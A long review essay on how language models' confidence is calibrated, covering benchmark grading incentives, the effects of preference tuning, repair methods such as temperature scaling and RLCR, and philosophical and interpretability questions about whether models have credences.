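Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. Model A says "I don't know" to the other 40. Model B guesses, with a 10% chance of being right each time. Model A scores 60. Model B averages 64 right answers and 36 wrong ones, so it ranks higher despite the errors.

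Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks. Nine grade responses as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives marks out of ten, but its marking scheme may still rate "I don't know" below a fair response that contains invented facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding new tests for hallucination will not help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

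Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions of existing benchmarks and take off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. (The paper prints two, which does not match its formula.) Model A still scores 60, but model B drops to 64 − 108 = −44.

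Some national exams penalise wrong answers, as did earlier tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering. One model can then, in principle, do best at every threshold, provided it has a good estimate of its chance of getting each question right. If the threshold is unstated, a cautious model and a bold one will each do better under some penalties, and developers will disagree about which penalty is fair.

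This argument about incentives isn't supported by an experiment that tunes models under both kinds of grading. It also explains guessing better than miscalibration. Right-or-wrong grading rewards model B for guessing, but it doesn't stop B from adding that it is only 10% sure. To stop that, the grading or the training has to penalise the hedge, as a reward model that favours high confidence would.

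The share of unknown answers on which a model guesses is therefore a poor guide to its calibration. Suppose model B gives 100% confidence to the 60 answers it knows and 10% to its guesses. It guesses on every question it can't answer, yet its ECE is zero. Model C says "I don't know" to 30 questions and answers the other 70 with complete confidence, getting 60 right. It guesses on only ten of the 40 questions it doesn't get right, or 25%, but the ECE of its answers is 14 points. Model C is the better choice for someone who wants few falsehoods, and model B for someone who wants to know how far to trust each answer. Large differences between models in how often they guess may reflect only how willing they are to answer.

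### Where the slogan is too simple

Tuning has several stages, and studies disagree about which one damages calibration. The tuned models in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' comparison were finished products, so the results don't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. In the Mistral comparison described in the previous section, the supervised version was better calibrated than the DPO version. But *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that supervised training on instructions damaged calibration significantly, and that RLHF afterwards did little further harm.

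These results can both be right. Supervised fine-tuning uses a proper scoring rule, but this protects calibration only on text like the training examples. A model trained repeatedly on a small or narrow set of examples can become overconfident about them, much as image classifiers do. In the 2023 study, calibration suffered more when training lasted longer and when the examples were synthetic and poorly distributed, and less when the researchers adjusted only a small part of the model. Xiao and colleagues then used supervised training to repair calibration. The choice of examples and the length of training may therefore matter as much as the method.

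The damage to calibration also varies between models that have been through similar training stages. Xiao and colleagues call poor calibration a universal issue in preference-tuned models, but they chose the four models they studied because those were poorly calibrated. They left out the official tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was decent. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an ECE of 12 to 17 points for a tuned model of the same family and size, so even the assessment of a single model can depend on the questions, the prompt and what counts as decent calibration.

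ECE can also mislead. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse, but for Llama 3 8B it gave a lower ECE than the supervised version in nine of 12 comparisons. On grade-school mathematics with written reasoning, ECE fell from 43.7 to 25.7 points while accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after. ECE therefore fell because the model was right more often while remaining almost certain of its answers. AUROC was 0.51 before and 0.52 after, so the lower ECE did not reflect better judgement of its own answers.

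Models' stated confidence may have been poorly calibrated even before preference tuning. The base models in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment had an average ECE of 39 points when they gave their confidence as percentages. Pretraining rewards a model for assigning accurate probabilities to the next words, but gives it much less practice at stating those probabilities as numbers.

According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, however, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the verbal confidence of tuned models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, was better calibrated than their answer probabilities. Asking the models to state their confidence as a number often halved the ECE. If so, preference tuning damaged the calibration of their answer probabilities more than that of their stated confidence.

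The newer results do not support this. With the chat template, the six tuned models had an average ECE of 22 points for answer probability and 61 for percentages. But the two figures come from different tasks. For answer probability, the models divided 100% among four options. For percentages, they judged each option separately, so three of every four answers they judged were wrong, and a habit of giving high numbers raised the ECE much more. The six models were also open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, while Tian and colleagues' set included the leading commercial models of 2023. The disagreement might disappear if someone ran both measures on the same models and the same answers.

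Evidence about the newest commercial models is limited because none of the releases that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed repeated OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4's calibration before and after tuning. Companies that sell access to closed models seldom publish the base versions, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. The GPT-5.2 experiment shows that ownership bias persists in a much more capable model than GPT-4, but it had no base version for comparison, so it cannot show how much calibration GPT-5.2 lost in tuning.

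## Whether tuning destroys the ability or blocks its expression

The poor calibration of tuned models may mean that preference tuning removed an ability the base model had, or only that it stopped the ability from showing. In the second case, the model would be like a driver who has fallen asleep, who can't drive but hasn't forgotten how.

### Seat, shape and situation

Sosa divides a competence into three parts and explains them with the example of a driver, which Carter quotes in *Virtue Epistemology, Enhancement and Control*. The seat is the basis of the skill in the driver's brain, nervous system and body, which she keeps "even while asleep or drunk". Her shape is the state she is in, such as being awake, sober and alert. Her situation is her surroundings, such as the road surface and the lighting. A driver with all three has a complete competence, while one with only the seat still has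 what Sosa calls the innermost competence.

Whether someone has the innermost competence to drive depends on whether she would drive reliably enough in proper shape and a proper situation, not on how she would drive on ice.

The line between seat and shape can be hard to draw, since drink also affects the brain. Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling, in *Manifesting One's Competences Successfully and Aptly*, consider an archer who always misses when drunk. He only has to sober up to shoot well again, whereas acquiring the skill took years of training. They think this contrast justifies treating drunkenness as a matter of shape rather than a loss of skill. Researchers could apply a similar test to language models by measuring how much work it takes to restore calibration.

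Philosophers call a disposition masked when it is present but something prevents it from showing. A fragile glass in thick packing won't break when dropped, but it is still fragile, because its structure is the same and it would break without the packing. If someone melts the glass down and makes a tougher one, the fragility is gone. Preference tuning could mask a model's ability to express calibrated confidence, as the packing masks fragility, or it could destroy that ability, as melting the glass destroys fragility.

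### What each hypothesis predicts

Sosa did not develop his analysis for language models, so applying it to them involves some choices. The seat would be whatever in the model's weights carries information about which answers are likely to be right. The shape would be how the rest of the model turns that information into confidence. The situation would include the question, its language, the wording of the prompt and the chat template. Tuning changes the weights, so it could damage either the seat or the shape, and its effects don't wear off as those of alcohol do.

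| Hypothesis | Confidence the model gives | Information inside the model | What a repair needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability lost | Separates right from wrong answers poorly | Little | Extensive training on right answers |
| Ability blocked | Separates them well, but on the wrong scale | Plenty | A small adjustment that works on most questions |
| Ability present but misreported | Stated confidence separates them poorly | Plenty, and answer probabilities may show it | A link between the information and the statement |

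More than one of these can be true of the same model. For example, its ability might be blocked in its answer probabilities and misreported in its verbal confidence.

### Changing the scale

A model computes a raw score for each option in a question, then converts the scores to probabilities. An option's probability is *e* to the power of its score, divided by the sum of these powers for all the options. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number, the temperature, before this conversion. Researchers usually choose the temperature that gives the best log score on questions with known answers.

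Suppose the two options in a question have raw scores of 4 and 0. The model's confidence in the first is

*e*⁴ / (*e*⁴ + *e*⁰) = 98%.

With a temperature of 2.5, the scores become 1.6 and 0, and the confidence falls to 83%. On another question, with scores of 2 and 0, confidence falls from 88% to 69%. The model is still more confident on the first question. With two options, no temperature can change this order, so AUROC stays the same. With four options, the model still picks the same answers, but the order of its confidence across questions can shift somewhat, because confidence also depends on how the other three options share the remaining probability.

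Temperature scaling therefore adds little or no discrimination. If the corrected confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the uncorrected confidence already did, and only its scale was wrong. But a low ECE after the correction doesn't prove that the confidence separates them. A model that is 99% confident in every answer to two-option questions, and right 60% of the time, needs a temperature of about 11 to bring its confidence down to 60%. Its ECE is then zero, but it has no discrimination, like the base-rate forecaster.

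A model that Anthropic had tuned with RLHF looked badly overconfident, but Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected this on several different tests by temperature scaling with a single temperature of 2.5. We would expect one small adjustment to work on many questions if tuning blocks the expression of calibration rather than destroying it.

Later results are less tidy. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* tested the four preference-tuned models that Xiao and colleagues had repaired. It fitted temperatures either on multiple-choice questions like those in the test or on a general set of instructions and responses. It also introduced Calibration for Large Models via Bilevel Optimization (CALM), a form of retraining with two nested parts:

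1. The inner part trains the model on right answers with the usual cross-entropy loss, but first adjusts the score of each token in the vocabulary with its own multiplier and shift. One temperature thus becomes many numbers.
2. The outer part chooses those multipliers and shifts to spread the model's probabilities as widely as possible on separate questions, without using their answers. The inner part keeps it from going so far that the model stops answering well.

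The table gives the ECE on multiple-choice questions, in percentage points.

| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature, similar questions | Temperature, general instructions | CALM, similar questions | CALM, general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Tulu) | 17.8 | 2.2 | 25.1 | 17.5 | 10.5 |
| Vicuna | 5.8 | 2.9 | 9.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| OLMo 2 | 11.2 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Mistral | 33.5 | 5.6 | 27.4 | 25.3 | 8.2 |

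If tuning had simply multiplied all of a model's scores by the same factor, a single temperature would restore its calibration on every kind of question. For three of these models, it clearly doesn't. The underlying ability could still be intact, but the distortion hiding it would have to vary with the task.

CALM did better than temperature scaling after training on general instructions in three of the four models, but it lowered the Mistral model's accuracy by 8 points, and the results for the Llama and Mistral models varied a good deal between runs. The outer part also pushes confidence down without any information about which answers are wrong. That would lower the ECE of an overconfident model whether or not its ability had survived, so the improvement doesn't favour any of the three hypotheses.

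Xiao and colleagues describe most preference-tuned models as "calibratable", meaning that their accuracy is below the highest level at which perfect calibration is possible. A model that guesses at random meets this condition, so the label is not evidence that tuning only blocks the ability. Better evidence is that their repair took only 3,000 labelled questions, which fits restoring a blocked ability better than teaching a new one.

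### Borrowing the base model's confidence

If tuning only blocks the ability, the base model's confidence should be a good guide for correcting the tuned model's, even when the right answers are unknown. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* by giving both versions of a model the same questions and looking for the temperature that brought the tuned version's probabilities closest to the base version's.

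At first this made the tuned model underconfident. When the two versions chose different answers, the base version often gave the tuned version's answer a low probability. If that probability was below 25% on a four-option question, the best temperature for that question was infinite, which makes all the options equally likely. Luo and colleagues solved this by using only the questions where both versions chose the same answer.

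Fitting one temperature for each MMLU subject lowered the ECE of the tuned Gemma 3 12B from 23.7 to 8.6 points, compared with 9.8 for temperatures fitted with the right answers. Luo and colleagues also used Gemma's base version to correct GPT-4o, lowering its ECE on medical exam questions from 21.2 to 7.0 points. A single temperature can't carry information about individual answers, so any discrimination in the corrected confidence must come from GPT-4o. *SupportCal* (2026) also fits one temperature against the base version, but gives some questions more weight than others.

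In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the ability inside the tuned model. They ran the same text through the base and tuned versions and recorded each one's final internal state, the list of numbers from which it computes its token scores. They fitted a linear map from the tuned version's states to the base version's, again without using correct answers. To get a confidence for one of the tuned model's answers, they applied the map, passed the result through the base version's output layer and averaged the token probabilities.

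On TriviaQA, this lowered the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 17.3 to 3.9 points. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, it fell only from 45.3 to 24.9, because the base version was also poorly calibrated there. When the base version assessed the same answers directly, its ECE was 3.1 points on TriviaQA and 24.6 on Natural Questions, so the map had recovered nearly all of the base version's calibration on both sets.

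Tan and colleagues conclude that tuning has "not entirely lost" the information needed for calibration. Three of their results support this:

- The map worked about equally well on question sets it had not been fitted to. Temperature scaling of the same Llama model did worse on unfamiliar sets, by an average of 8.9 points of ECE.
- Further tuning didn't make the repair harder. For three successive versions of OLMo 2, the uncorrected ECE on TriviaQA rose from 16.3 to 19.6 and then 21.2 points. With the map it was 5.8, 2.7 and 3.1.
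- On MMLU, the tuned Llama model's Brier score was 0.180 with Luo and colleagues' method and 0.150 with the map, although ECE was below 5 points with both. Since the accuracy of the answers was the same, most of the difference must be in resolution. The internal state thus seems to have contained information that the model's own probabilities did not show. The gap was smaller for OLMo 2 and absent for Qwen2.5.

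The map has millions of adjustable parameters, while a temperature has only one, so part of the skill might be in the map. But a linear map can only recombine information already in the tuned model's final state. For answers to factual questions, this result is the best evidence that much of the model's internal basis for the ability survives tuning.

### When stated confidence carries no information

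Verbal confidence shows a different pattern. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked the tuned version of Gemma 3 4B for a percentage after each answer to 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55. The spread of its probabilities for the first token of the answer had an AUROC of 0.70, and a simple classifier applied to its internal state reached 0.84. We would expect this if the ability is present but the stated percentages don't reflect it.

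Cacioli then tried to teach the model to report the information. The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times, and the number of right answers determined the confidence it should state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Under the preregistered plan, Cacioli kept only questions whose most common answer was right. Almost all the remaining targets were therefore high, and AUROC fell to 0.51.

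After that failure, Cacioli trained the model on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.77. A control model trained on the same targets in random order stayed at 0.50. But the repaired model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Its 5% answers were right 22% of the time and its 95% answers 77% of the time, for an ECE of about 18 points. Its accuracy also fell from 57% to 50%. The training thus produced discrimination without good calibration, the opposite of what temperature scaling can do.

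It is less clear that the training gave the model access to information it already had. The training targets depended on graded answers, so the model may have newly learned which kinds of trivia questions it gets wrong. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.62.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made calibration part of the reward in reinforcement learning. In their method, RLCR, the model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence *q*. It earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty for its confidence. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

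*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*. It is then *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the reward for right answers, it could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. The log score would bring this problem back even with that reward. An answer given with an honest 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake.

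Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They compared RLCR with ordinary training that rewards only right answers, and measured the models' stated confidence on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

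| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 53 points | 0.54 | 40 points | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 | 46 points | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 | 21 points | 0.68 |

RLCR training started from a base model, so there was no damage from preference tuning to undo. It made stated confidence informative where it had been almost worthless. On HotpotQA, the answer probabilities of the model trained only for right answers already had an AUROC of 0.72, so RLCR may mainly have taught the model to state available information rather than given it a new ability. On the other six datasets, answer probability reached only 0.60, compared with 0.68 for RLCR, so RLCR seems to have added something there.

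When the model trained only for right answers was prompted to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. The drop should have been much larger if the model had needed only a better prompt. RLCR without the analysis reached 9 points, so most of the improvement came from the training.

*RL-ARC* (2026) extends this approach by also using the confidence stated in a model's reasoning. Both methods need correct answers for training. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) trained a language model without them. They had the model attempt each question ten times and ranked the attempts by how far the probability of each answer token exceeded that of the next most likely token. They then trained a reward model on this ranking and used that reward model to train the language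 model.

The results were mixed. For Gemma 2 2B on easy science questions, ECE fell from 16.1 to 5.1 points with PPO but rose to 18.8 with DPO. PPO hardly changed it on grade-school mathematics. The improvement on science questions also has little to do with the overconfidence that preference tuning causes. The model got 97% of those questions right, so overconfidence can account for at most 3 of the initial 16.1 points. The rest was underconfidence, which rewarding confident answers would naturally reduce.

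### Corrections from outside

An engineer who fits a temperature using labelled answers learns something about the model that the model did not use, so the resulting calibration arguably belongs to the engineer. One could object that people also learn to correct their confidence from feedback. A forecaster may notice that it rained on only half the days when she said 70%, and lower her later forecasts. But she changes her own judgement, whereas dividing a model's scores by the temperature leaves the model unchanged.

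That difference depends partly on what we count as part of the model. A model computes its scores by multiplying its final internal state by the weights of its output layer. An engineer can divide those weights by 2.5 once and get exactly the same corrected probabilities without an extra program. It would be odd if this change gave the model a new ability.

The objection bears on how much credit the model deserves, but much less on whether its ability survived tuning. A patient who reads an eye chart through an optician's lenses still shows that her retina works. Labelled answers are a bigger problem when researchers use them to retrain the whole model, because the retraining can teach it something new. The repairs by Luo's and Tan's groups avoid this problem because they used no correct answers.

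Sosa limits how someone can acquire a competence. He writes that athletes' drug-enhanced dispositions to succeed "did not remain competences". Carter explains that this limit applies to enhancement beyond normal healthy levels, not to medicine that restores them. A repair that returns a tuned model to its base version's calibration would resemble medicine, while RLCR would resemble enhancement. But a language model has no natural state of health, and engineers produced every disposition it has, so applying the limit strictly might leave models with no competences. Carter also finds the limit too strict for people, because it would deny knowledge to someone who reached a true belief using modafinil, a drug that improves attention.

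### How stable a competence must be

In 1980 Sosa described intellectual virtues as "stable dispositions", according to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*. A base model's calibration can disappear after fairly brief tuning, so perhaps it was never stable enough to be a competence.

This requires too much stability. A brain injury can end a driver's competence without showing that she never had it. Sosa also allows that a shot can be apt even if the archer could easily have been unable to shoot, for instance because lightning nearly struck him. A competence can therefore be easy to lose, but it has to be dependable while its underlying basis stays the same. For a model, this means being dependable across different questions, wordings and ways of asking, as long as the weights are the same.

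Deciding which shapes and situations count as proper is harder. If we could choose them freely, we could call almost any archer competent by picking the right wind. Sosa answers that a society's interest in good performance helps fix the conditions, which is why we judge eyesight in good light and not in thick fog. People use tuned models through a chat template, on whatever subject they need help with, without first fitting a temperature for each subject. Under those conditions, many of the tuned models in these experiments lack a complete competence, even where the innermost competence survives.

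A correction built into the model could complete its competence at calibration if it worked across the subjects people ask about. Tan and colleagues' map comes closest to this, but its expected calibration error (ECE) of 25 points on Natural Questions is still far too high for someone deciding which answers to check.

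## What the confidence signals inside a model represent

Tan and colleagues' repair worked because a tuned model's internal state contains information about which of its answers are likely to be right. That information could be the model's own confidence, or it could only be data that researchers use to compute a confidence score.

### Is there a credence to measure?

Keeling and Street argue that researchers mean it literally when they attribute confidence to models. In their view, these attributions aren't shorthand for the probability of the next token, because researchers attribute confidence in claims like "Fincher directed *Fight Club*", which is about a film. They also argue that researchers want more than useful numbers. Many researchers say they want honest models, and some warn that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only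 if having a degree of confidence differs from producing the right number.

Researchers who say that a language model has degrees of confidence can mean it literally and still be wrong. Keeling and Street use "credence" to mean a mental state that, together with what an agent wants, causes what it does. They give little weight to a model's own reports of such states, because training teaches the model to reproduce the way people talk about their confidence. A model's abilities are more promising evidence. If a model can find its way around a simulated environment and then describe the layout, it may have degrees of confidence about where things are, but it may also be relying on statistical patterns in text.

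Researchers have also trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal state to predict whether a statement is true. These do better than chance, so the internal state contains information about truth. Keeling and Street reply that this information could reflect something other than belief. For instance, if a model had desires that happened to be stronger for true statements, a probe would work just as well. A successful probe also doesn't show that the state it detects comes in degrees.

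Keeling and Street's doubts about measurement apply to all the usual methods. The percentage a model gives when it states its confidence depends partly on chance, because a program picks each token partly at random. Agreement among sampled answers depends on the user's settings. A program that picks only from the most probable tokens will get nearly the same answer every time, however unsure the model is. Keeling and Street think the settings used in training avoid this distortion, but they know of no mechanism that would make the spread of answers reflect a credence. Later work on self-prediction by Nakkiran and colleagues offers a mechanism that connects the spread to accuracy in base models, but it doesn't show that the spread reflects a mental state.

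Answer probability has a different problem, because it belongs to strings of tokens and credences belong to propositions. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way to convert one into the other. They ask the model whether a claim is true, add up the probabilities of every way of agreeing and every way of disagreeing, and define

credence = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree)).

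Suppose a model asked about Fincher gives 70% probability to "yes" and its equivalents, 10% to "no" and its equivalents, 12% to "probably" and 8% to replies that avoid the question. Counting only the yes and no answers, its credence is 70/80, or 87.5%.

Keeling and Street consider a formula of the same form and reject it because it ignores "probably", which expresses an attitude to the claim just as "yes" does. Hofweber and colleagues leave hedges out on purpose. They think a speaker's hedges should match the speaker's credence, and researchers can only check this if they measure the two separately. That seems a good answer, but it doesn't address Keeling and Street's other objection that a model's probabilities change when someone rewords the question, so the formula gives one proposition several credences.

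### Beliefs and the text they come from

Hofweber and colleagues also ask whether a model has any beliefs for the formula to measure. Carrying information isn't enough, since tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow has no beliefs about it. Hofweber and colleagues are willing to assume that a model's internal states represent the world, but not every representation is a belief. A belief is defective if it is false, while other representations need not be. For example, someone who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant can imagine being one without making a mistake, but would be mistaken to believe it.

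They use this standard to argue that base models have no beliefs. Pretraining adjusts a model's internal states so that they help predict text. If a false but simpler picture of the world predicted the text better, a base model with that picture would be working as it should. Truth is therefore not the standard for any of its states, so none of them is a belief.

Post-training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, internal states survive training partly because they help the model produce true answers, and doing so can become part of their function. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a camera to the model, or training it on text that developers chose because it was true, could have the same effect. They conclude that tuned models "might well have beliefs", but admit that raters can only reward what they believe to be true.

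The argument may set too strict a standard for belief. Natural selection shaped human perception for survival, and false but useful perceptions would also have helped people survive, yet people have beliefs. Perhaps a state can have the function of being true if being true is how it usually helps. Some states of a base model might then have that function.

If the argument is right, though, it poses a problem for the view that calibration reveals a model's credences. Base models, which are often well calibrated, would have no beliefs and so no degrees of belief, while tuned models, which might have beliefs, tend to be overconfident.

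### Deciding whether to answer

Keeling and Street's definition suggests a test, since a credence should help to cause what a model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied one decision that ought to depend on confidence, which is whether to answer a question or decline. They used 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA, each with four options, and tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, and models from DeepSeek and Qwen with 671 and 80 billion parameters. The experiment had four phases:

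1. The models had to choose an option. The researchers recorded the answer probability and then, in a separate prompt, asked for verbal confidence on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain".
2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to decline. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.
3. The researchers altered Gemma's internal state while it made this choice.
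4. The researchers told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%.

In the second phase, GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. It got 69.1% of the others right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. The probability it assigned to its answer in the first phase, when it could not decline, predicted which questions it would decline. This probability had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search of Wikipedia found related text. The other models showed the same general pattern but differed in caution. Gemma was equally likely to decline or answer at 38% confidence, and DeepSeek's model at 74%.

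A correlation like this could arise without confidence causing anything, so in the third phase the researchers used activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal state while it runs. To find the numbers, they took 25 questions on which Gemma clearly preferred its answer to declining and 25 on which it barely did, and calculated the difference between the two groups' average internal states. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference did not simply reflect whether its answers were right or wrong. They then added or subtracted this difference while Gemma answered 500 other questions. Gemma declined about 28% of these without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

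This shows that something in Gemma's internal state controls whether it answers, but it is weaker evidence that this is confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the 50 questions partly by how much probability Gemma gave to declining, so steering may have changed its tendency to decline rather than its confidence. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from declining to the real options. But Gemma always gave the response with the highest probability, so that shift is nearly the same thing as the decision to answer.

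The fourth phase tested whether the models could follow an instruction about their own confidence. A model that is 80% confident should start to decline when the threshold passes 80%. Curves fitted to the results put the switch at 46% for GPT-4o, 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen's model and 76% for DeepSeek's, so at this level of confidence all four declined too readily. Gemma almost ignored the threshold in the original prompt, so the researchers had another model write 20 rewordings and used the one that made Gemma decline most often at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's ability to follow the threshold is therefore not very stable, since it depends on how the same instruction is worded.

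The "80%" in these results is also an adjusted figure. Kumaran and colleagues rescaled the models' answer probabilities using temperatures fitted on another 1,000 questions with known answers, which reduced the ECE from between 24 and 39 points to between 3 and 11.

In Gemma, the signal behind these decisions revealed little about whether an answer was correct. Its answer probability had an AUROC of 0.63, and a probe of its internal state just before the answer reached only 0.59. In the other three models, answer probability did better, at 0.68 to 0.75. (The paper reports 0.81 to 0.90 for the questions used to fit the temperatures, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.) The researchers conclude that Gemma declines on the basis of its confidence and has no separate information about whether it is right. They also found information in its internal state about whether it would decline,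 beyond what answer probability and verbal confidence captured, but do not yet know what that information is.

### Where stated confidence comes from

A model might work out its verbal confidence only when someone asks for it, perhaps by picking a number that sounds plausible. Or it might assess its answer while giving it and store the result. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. Their prompt contained the question, the answer Gemma had given earlier, a line break and then a request for a confidence label.

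The order matters because the internal state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The state at the line break therefore can't reflect the request for a label, which comes later. If changing that state changes the label, the model must have assessed its answer before it reached the request.

Steering at the line break raised and lowered the stated confidence, while steering at the next token had no effect. The strongest evidence came from swapping the line-break state between questions. When the state from a question Gemma was unsure about replaced the state from one it was confident about, Gemma's stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swaps between two confident cases did not cause this drop.

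The researchers also cut some of the connections that let one token's state draw on another's. Gemma writes its label from the last token of the prompt. Cutting that token off from the question and answer changed about 10% of the labels, no more than cutting it off from an irrelevant token. Cutting it off from the line break changed about 21% with a short prompt but had no effect with the original one, possibly because the information could travel through the hundred or so tokens in between. The line break therefore seems to be an important route for the information, but not the only one.

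Verbal confidence also reflected more than the answer's probability. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variation in verbal confidence, while the internal state at the line break explained 38%. Steering at the point where Gemma chooses the answer's first token had no effect on the label. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model carries out a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

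"Richer" here does not mean "more accurate". The average log probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for verbal confidence. Some of the extra information may be unrelated to correctness. For example, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own, whereas an evaluation of fit alone would not depend on whose answer it appeared to be.

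A similar pattern appeared with a numerical scale, with mathematics and exam questions, and in a small Qwen model. It also appeared in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, but disrupting the line break alone had little effect there because the written reasoning also carried information about confidence. These results are evidence against the suspicion that a model merely picks a plausible number. In the models tested, verbal confidence depends on an internal state that forms along with the answer, which meets much of the condition of an internal basis.

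### Do answer scores measure evidence?

A confidence signal can have a low ECE whether it measures the evidence for an answer or is a rough preference that happens to predict correctness. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues tried to tell these apart with a test that neuroscientists have used on animals.

The test needs a task in which the experimenter controls the evidence, such as judging which of two patches has the higher contrast. Let Δ be the strength of the stimulus, positive when it favours answer A and negative when it favours B. An ideal observer doesn't perceive Δ exactly, but has a noisy impression

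*d* = Δ + noise,

and chooses A if *d* is above zero. The further *d* is from zero, the more likely the choice is to be right. Nobody can observe *d* directly in a language model, so the researchers used the gap between the raw scores for A and B. If that gap is a reading of *d*, four patterns should appear:

1. The model chooses A more often as the stimulus favours A more strongly.
2. The average gap moves steadily towards A as the stimulus does.
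3. Among stimuli of equal strength, answers with a larger gap are more often right.
4. As the stimulus gets stronger, the size of the gap grows on right answers and shrinks on wrong ones.

The last pattern, the folded-X, is the most demanding. With a strong stimulus, *d* is usually far on the correct side of zero. The observer is wrong only when noise pushes *d* past zero, and the noise seldom pushes it much further. The table shows the results for normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

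| Strength of stimulus | Share right | Average size of *d* when right | Average size of *d* when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

A signal can predict correctness without behaving like this. For example, if a model's confidence depended only on how easy the question was, it would rise with the strength of the stimulus on both right and wrong answers.

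Language models lack the noise of a nervous system, so the same image always produces the same scores. The researchers therefore made many images of equal strength that differed in irrelevant details, such as the exact positions of the shapes. They tested Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and the reasoning model Gemini Flash 3 on judgements of contrast, size and shape. The folded-X appeared in every combination they analysed except Gemma 3 on contrast, where the gap on wrong answers stayed flat instead of shrinking. They left out Gemma 4's results on size because the model performed close to chance.

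A memory-based task, which is more relevant to factual questions, gave similar results. Qwen's model compared the populations of two cities in each of 50,000 pairs and got only 61.8% right, but the gap still predicted which answers were right among equally hard pairs. The folded-X pattern also appeared, and it was even clearer in Gemma 3.

The pattern did not appear when Qwen's model and Gemini answered questions about blurred pictures of simple objects, such as whether there were equal numbers of two kinds. The gap still helped predict which answers were right after allowing for the amount of blur, but on wrong answers it stayed flat or grew as the pictures became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues regard this as unresolved rather than a failure, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, so it is unclear what an ideal observer would do. That is reasonable, but it means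 the best evidence comes only from tasks much simpler than most of what people ask a chatbot.

The four patterns also can't show whether the gap represents the chance of being right or only the raw strength of the evidence. A person seen in fog and another seen in daylight might look equally like your neighbour. The raw evidence is equally strong, but you should be less confident about the person in the fog. A signal that reflected only raw strength would still produce all four patterns if the reliability of the evidence stayed constant. Whenever reliability changed, the signal would need a new conversion into probabilities, which might be one reason why a single temperature often doesn't work across different kinds of question.

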